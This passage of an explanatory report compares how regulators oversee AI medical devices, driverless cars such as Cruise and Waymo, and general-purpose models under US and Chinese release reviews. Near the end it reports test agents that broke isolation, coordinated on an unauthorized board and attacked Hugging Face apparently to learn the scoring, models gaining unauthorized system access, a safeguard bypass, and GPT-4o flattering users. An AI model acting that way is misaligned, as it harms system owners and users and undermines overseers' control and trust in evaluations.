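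Few companies have used the option so far. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had an authorized plan. For the other 90%, a significant improvement still requires another submission, which gives their makers a reason to hold improvements for a combined submission or not make them.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk. Amendments agreed in May 2026 settled a long dispute by keeping them in that category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before sale. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer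 specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, an approach similar to the FDA's change control plan.

The Act differs more from FDA rules in what it requires between changes. Developers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use. FDA clearance through 510(k) brings no equivalent general duty to look for a decline in performance. A company whose program for detecting brain bleeds never changed would have no reason to use a change control plan, but under the Act it would still have to find out whether the program was missing more bleeds than before.

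None of this applies to medical devices yet. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The later date covers medical technology. Until then, Europe relies on its existing device laws, and nobody can say whether the new monitoring duty helps find faults sooner.

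The transition could also discourage improvements. According to MedDeviceGuide, a compliance website, a company may keep selling a type of device that was on the market before the deadline without a new assessment, but a significant design change brings the full requirements of the Act. A company that could make its program somewhat better may then decide that the improvement isn't worth the paperwork. The industry group MedTech Europe has complained that the definition of a substantial modification is unclear, DLA Piper reports. Its members benefit from looser rules, but an unclear threshold would make cautious companies update less, which is bad for patients too.

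### Monitoring in hospitals

The FDA has not yet settled its position on monitoring. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and asked how companies should monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency received more than 500 comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the year from October 2026 include final guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. That guidance has been a draft since January 2025.

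The agency has also hired ECRI to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a national system that will analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work more modestly, as helping to develop a way to evaluate devices in use. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will take some time, and the project adds no enforcement power to act on them.

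Pooling data from many hospitals could still help reviewers detect a decline much sooner. Suppose the brain-bleed program's detection rate falls from 92% to 82%. Reviewers would need about 60 bleeds to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. A hospital that sees five bleeds a month would take a year to collect that many, while twenty such hospitals together would take less than three weeks. This assumes that a radiologist reads every scan carefully enough to find the bleeds the program missed.

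In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker pointed out that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to audit these reviews and to decide, before they install a device, who has the authority to switch it off.

### Version, update process or developer

A regulator that approves one exact version knows what its evidence applies to. But AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from submission to clearance. A company that updated its program every month and waited for clearance each time would have four newer versions ready before the first reached patients. Approving each version separately suits software that seldom changes, or changes risky enough to justify a delay of several months.

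Approving the developer would be fastest, and it is closest to how a doctor's license works, since a doctor may adopt new methods without asking the board. The FDA tried this in a pilot from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers. A company's size and standing are also no substitute for evidence about its device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly, though their products may also be more widely used, so that more people find the faults.

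Regulators should approve the update process when changes are frequent and a test can measure what matters, as it can for bleeds on a scan. They still have to examine the first version, because a sound update process may preserve a bad program's faults. A new purpose should need a new approval, since the old tests don't measure how well the program serves it. The plan should also specify how far performance in hospitals may fall before the company must withdraw the program or return to an earlier version. This would cover cases like Epic's, where the same software was used on different patients.

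A process is harder to approve when the device uses a general-purpose model from another company. If that company updates its model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. The maker would have to keep using the version it tested, or repeat every test before switching to a new one.

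## Driverless cars: permits, crash reports and suspensions

Driverless cars, like AI medical devices, run on software that their makers keep changing after approval. California approves these cars through a series of permits and then requires reports on how they drive.

To get a driver's license in California, a person takes a vision test, a knowledge test and a short road test. The license can last for decades, usually without another road test. The examiner sees only a few miles of driving, but almost anyone who can merge and park also knows not to move a car with somebody underneath it. Nobody can assume that software that can merge and park knows this too, and the same problem arises with medical examinations.

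California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves driverless cars in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Anyone who drives the cars remotely needs a permit, while staff who only advise the software need an ordinary driver's license, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and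 the new rules leave its separate requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington (2026). New York City similarly requires Uber drivers to hold a second license.

Under the new rules, companies must report much more after approval than a human driver has to. They must give the DMV data on collisions, miles driven, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. When a car breaks a traffic law, the police can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Some of these provisions take effect in stages.

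Federal rules focus on reporting. Fraade-Blanar pointed out in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (2020) that the traditional federal vehicle standards do not address automated driving. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though in June 2025 it raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. As of July 2026 it still had no national requirement to report mileage, so for most companies outsiders can count crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate.

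### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation behind the rule of three, with each mile as a trial, gives the distance n that the cars must cover without a death:

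n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even that test would reject most cars that should pass. At the human rate, there would be three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so a car as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing that distance without one, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Kalra and Paddock found that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

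Injuries and ordinary crashes are more useful measures because they are more common. It takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that the injury rate is no worse than the human one, and 1.6 million miles without a crash to show the same for reported crashes. California requires 50,000 miles, far less than either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in four cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage requirement can expose a very unsafe car, but evidence that a car is safe enough to approve has to come mostly from the safety case, which the company writes.

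Simulation can supply many more miles without endangering the public, and it can repeat dangerous situations that a test car might meet once in years. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the open-source driving program Autoware Universe in about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. But the simulator gave the program the exact location of every vehicle and traffic light, so it tested the program's route planning but not its ability to detect them.

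A good result in simulation is weaker evidence than a bad one, because it depends on the simulator including the right hazards in the right proportions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, simulated real fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions show that the software avoids many human mistakes, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human crashes do not include them.

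Kalra and Paddock concluded that uncertainty would remain even with simulation, and recommended pilot programs and rules designed to change as evidence came in. While regulators wait for proof, people keep dying in crashes that better cars might have prevented. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, add that a focus on safety at introduction misses what happens as the cars improve. By June 2026, almost six years after opening its service to the public in Phoenix, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes. A regulator who required such a test before deployment would have prevented the company from collecting the evidence for it.

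The 275-million-mile calculation also assumes that the system and its use do not change, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Each software update weakens that assumption.

### Cruise loses its permits

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held DMV permits for both driverless testing and commercial deployment. That August the utilities commission let it carry passengers in San Francisco around the clock; its driverless taxi service there had previously run only at night (CalMatters, 2023). The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before allowing such expansion, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023).

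On October 2, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's suspension order. This may have injured her further, although pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a crash.

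Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, and SFBay reported that the DMV received the full video on October 13 after asking for it. Cruise told VentureBeat that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had sent federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

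The DMV suspended both permits on October 24, effective immediately and with no set end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV cited the danger to pedestrians and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

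One freak collision, started by a human driver, is weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people. But the same software would probably have done the same thing in every other Cruise car that stopped on top of a pedestrian. And because so little mileage had been published, the DMV judged the fleet mainly by studying individual crashes, which it could do only if Cruise reported them honestly.

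No permit stage had revealed the fault, and the decisive evidence was a recording held by Cruise. If NHTSA had not known about the dragging, the DMV might have kept believing that the car had braked and stopped. Cruise's cars kept operating for 22 days after the collision, and ten of those days passed between the first meeting and the DMV receiving the full video. Sending the recording automatically after every serious crash would have prevented the argument over what Cruise had shown and most of that delay.

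The DMV still acted much faster than Tennessee's medical board did with dangerous doctors, perhaps partly because San Franciscans could use Waymo instead. Suspending Waymo today would be harder, since it completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The 2026 rules widen the DMV's choice of penalties by letting it limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather. This should make officials less reluctant to act when a fault appears only in some conditions.

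### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage and its crashes, so its record is the best evidence on how a driverless fleet performs. The company's own researchers compare that record with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues did a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, because companies must report even scrapes that most people would ignore.

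| Injury crashes, excluding freeways | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| 95% confidence interval | about 79% to 85% | about 68% to 89% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in graphs, so the Waymo interval in the table is calculated from the company's crash counts and treats the rate for human drivers as exact. The table's other interval is for nonfatal injuries. For all crashes that a person would probably have reported, Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

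Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million Waymo miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

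The two studies agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes but not on how often human drivers have them. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the estimated reduction depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 74%.

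Results also varied by city. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin their rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting to the police might explain San Francisco's weaker result, and considered the human standard far too low. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars had driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

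Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can be hurt. Almost half of the Waymo vehicles in the reportable crashes were empty. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. If Waymo's cars drive two miles for every mile a customer travels, the company's 68% advantage in reportable crashes shrinks to about 37% per passenger mile. But human taxi drivers also cover many miles without passengers, so a comparison with them would probably favor Waymo more.

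None of these objections seems large enough to erase the difference, and the IIHS study is especially persuasive because its authors don't work for Waymo. But they had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and make subjective judgments about which crashes people would report. They also warned that the results may not apply to other companies or new cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that files federal crash reports and finds a pattern of crash types consistent with Waymo's results, but it doesn't use mileage, so it can't show whether the other companies crash less than people do.

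Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software. If a new version were no safer than a human driver, then based on Waymo's figures it would have about 19 injury crashes in its first five million miles, instead of the usual three or so. The company should notice that quickly. But only about one of those crashes would involve a serious injury, which is too few to prove that anything had changed.

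### School buses and shared faults

Some dangerous faults don't cause crashes. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past while the stop signs were out. None of these cars hit a child, so the fault would not have appeared in any comparison of crash rates. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

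Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas a person who ignores school buses endangers the children on one route. If each of 3,000 cars met a stopped bus once a week and drove past it 1% of the time, the fleet would make 30 illegal passes a week. A software recall can reach the whole fleet without any car visiting a garage, but correcting 3,000 human drivers would take years of tickets and lessons.

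The repair also needs checking. Austin's school district reported five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo told the district that a software update had addressed the problem. The district knew this only because its cameras were still recording. California's new notices of noncompliance could provide similar evidence about other traffic violations, but only those that a police officer sees.

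## General-purpose models: release reviews in the United States and China

California can base its permits for driverless cars on miles driven and crashes because every car does the same job. A general-purpose model may translate a letter for one user and search software for security flaws for the next, so a government that reviews it before release must first decide which dangers to look for. American officials chose to focus on hacking risks in 2026 and kept their standard secret. China has focused on political and other unlawful content since 2023, and it publishes the pass marks.

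### Early proposals

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made an early case for such reviews in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them. They proposed safety standards, registration and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. Developers would assess risks and admit outside testers before release, and monitor the model afterward. Some of the authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover.

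In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) turned the idea into two required approvals for the largest projects, one before a large training run and one before deployment. Monitoring would continue after deployment. Salvador thought the hardest problems included deciding what evidence would show that a model was ready and designing experiments reliable enough to provide it. The American government began reviewing releases in 2026, before anyone had solved either problem and without a law establishing the two approvals.

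### The American reviews of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. They doubted that the president could legally force developers into a review. But the leading developers already voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, so Ball and Frazier suggested that CAISI test each model two or three weeks before its release.

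A draft executive order in May would have allowed 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that President Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, after a phone call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could become licensing.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The partners' access may itself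 come well before the public launch. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defense. On June 12 the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

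The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older and much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

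Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and fix them proactively, according to a letter described by DW. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days and then unavailable for 19, returned worldwide on July 1.

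When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 companies received the model on June 26 and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such approval the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

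### Whether this is licensing in practice

A license is compulsory, but no law required OpenAI to get permission to release GPT-5.6, and the company said it limited the release in response to a request. Critics argue that it had little choice. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its newest products overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

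This criticism comes from several political directions. The Center for American Progress is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as a disguised system of compulsory preapproval. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks the arrangement may be worse than a formal agency, because an agency would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private (Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*). The news site Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, objected that the government acted only after release and without agreed thresholds, which disrupted customers everywhere.

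The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, views the order more favorably. OpenAI already gave trusted cyber defenders early access to some models, and the institute believes the order standardized that practice while giving the government earlier warning of new abilities. This describes the order fairly but does not explain the June 12 directive, which was based on export law and applied to a company that had already let the government test its safeguards.

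The order's promise not to require licenses, in section 3(c), limits only what that section authorizes and leaves other laws alone. The Center for American Progress therefore overstates the conflict when it calls the directive a stark contradiction of that promise. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export law a strained fit for such a directive, partly because text a model might produce in the future does not exist yet and so is hard to treat as exported technology. An export-control category would have covered the models themselves, but it was part of a Biden-era rule that the administration had rescinded in 2025.

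Some critics have the opposite complaint. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer, or a cooperative one that changes its mind. The article proposes making the review compulsory for hacking, where testing is relatively objective because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. Both complaints have merit, since the order formally binds nobody, yet the government was able to remove a product used around the world on grounds it did not publish.

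Objective tests of hacking also leave regulators with the hard judgment of whether a result is dangerous. The government and Anthropic could both see that Fable 5 had found the flaws described in Amazon's report, but they disagreed about whether this was dangerous. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. The bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first if weaker models can find the same flaws. A regulator that counted only successful exploits would miss whether they added anything to what existing tools can do.

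### The dangers of an unpublished standard

The White House finished its framework for these reviews by August 1 and decided not to publish it, although only the tests and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

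Some secrecy is reasonable. Medical examiners keep new questions secret, and a published hacking test might also give attackers ideas. But examiners publish the syllabus, the pass mark and how to appeal. One critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) made the same distinction, accepting that the test might need to be classified but not that the way the program works should be.

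Hidden rules put small developers at a disadvantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that small developers have objected to the secrecy. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that officials have not briefed may not take part because they don't know the terms. If three large companies can comment on the rules while their smaller rivals cannot read them, the rules may come to favor the large companies, much as North Carolina's teeth-whitening policy favored its dentists.

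Outsiders also have difficulty telling a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so some observers suspected that the June directive was a punishment. The Center for American Progress accepts that the directive may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could approve a favored company's model and hold back a competitor's. It also worries that officials could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, and not the other's. Nobody has shown that this kind of favoritism has happened, but published criteria and written reasons would make it easier to rule out.

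The public may also learn less from the tests than before. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, as the group explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

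### China's filing system

China's system looks much more like a professional examination. Under rules in force since August 2023, if a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening it to the Chinese public. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually only has to register it with the local office. The rules do not cover models that a company only develops, uses internally or offers abroad. The agency had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024.

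Officially a filing is a notification, but a company normally cannot launch its service until the regulator accepts the filing. The company first tests the service itself and submits the results. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, sets out the tests and lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The company writes its own test questions to cover these risks. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on the 2024 document.

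| What the test measures | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers when it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would pass the second test but fail the third, which includes ordinary questions about China's history, culture and system of government. Utah's measure of agreement between AI and doctors has no similar check against a system that scores well by always giving the same answer.

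Companies must also check their training data. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Automated checks must cover at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of the items checked must pass.

A service can pass the first test while giving 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The refusal test is less precise because it uses a smaller sample. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions, two points below the pass mark, has about a 10% chance of passing, which takes 285 refusals out of 300. If it fails, the company can adjust the model and try again.

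Applicants write their own questions, so they could also train a model to pass them. The regulator's own tests guard against this. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with large batches of questions, many about political topics and Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed months later. Even with published pass marks, then, companies can only partly predict whether they will pass.

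After filing, companies must take complaints from users, stop unlawful output when they find it, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. They must also repeat the safety assessment after an important update, though they organize it themselves. The regulator also looks for services that did not file. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including some of these.

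Passing China's review is evidence that a chatbot mostly follows the state's content rules. It is weak evidence about how well the model could attack a network, because the tests do not measure that. The American review has the opposite gap, so a model that passed it could still give users dangerous medical advice. Neither approval is enough to trust a model in general, and an American company that dislikes its own government's secrecy would still find little reason to prefer what China tests.

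### What a release review can miss

The American and British governments, private organizations and Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. They found no universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But within three days of the launch, the government had a report of a narrower bypass. Anthropic had warned that this would happen, because it doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses.

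More testing would help only up to a point. Suppose evaluators hold 10,000 independent conversations with a model and see no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%. If 100 million people each have one conversation a day, there could still be up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The rule assumes that later conversations resemble the tests. Attackers can try thousands of unusual requests until one works and then share it, so the limit does not hold for deliberate misuse. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

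Some failures are ones that nobody thought to measure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In one widely shared example, it endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medicine. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had tested the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the release evaluations measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, yet OpenAI went ahead because the evaluation and user test results were positive. It later concluded that this was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block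 a launch even when test scores are good.

Customers' ratings failed here much as they might for an electrician. People enjoy praise, so a model that flatters them can score well with the users it misleads. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The American review of 2026 would probably not have caught the flaw either, because it measures hacking ability and applies to new models that cross a threshold, whereas this flaw arrived in an update. It was discovered because people were using the updated model.

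A review at release also comes too late for harm that occurs during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

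The break-in also casts doubt on statistics from tests that count many agents as separate trials. If 1,200 isolated agents complete a task without a dangerous failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.25%. But agents that share a message board can copy one another, so the group may provide little more evidence than a single trial. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, so evaluators need to confirm isolation before they count each agent as a separate trial.

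A stricter release rule could even increase this kind of risk if it led developers to run more tests of dangerous abilities in poorly isolated environments. The remedy is to control the tests themselves, with working isolation, someone watching network traffic and the ability to stop every agent at once. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack, which OpenAI has called a "warning shot", was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

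### Reports, audits and resident evaluators

State laws put more weight on what developers do over time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws also protect whistleblowers and require reports on each model's risks, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

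How useful these reports are depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior. A break-in during an evaluation might not qualify if nobody was hurt. The GPT-4o update almost certainly would not have qualified, since the law is aimed at catastrophes. Drug regulators and aviation authorities learn a great deal from minor incidents and near misses, but these laws leave most such events in AI unreported.

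Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which outsiders cannot confirm from its public reports. But a developer that updates its model every month will release twelve versions between audits, so an audit is better suited to judging the process that produces the updates than to finding a fault in any one of them.

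OpenAI wants Congress to copy these three state laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its proposal would also strengthen CAISI. A single national rule would spare small companies the cost of following many different ones, but it would also stop states from responding when they discover a gap, such as a definition of incidents that leaves out the Hugging Face attack.

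Evaluators who work inside a company can see problems much sooner than an annual auditor. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared their role to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

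Such access addresses the weakness exposed by the Cruise case, in which a regulator depended on the company to hand over the decisive recording. An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal test results and might notice that testers were uneasy about a model before its release. METR's position is still weaker than that of bank examiners, who have access by law and are backed by a regulator that can penalize the bank. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, so METR may hesitate to publish a finding that could end the arrangement. At OpenAI, a serious problem may lie just outside all four agreed scopes.

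### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would combine entry approval with continuing checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading lab. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

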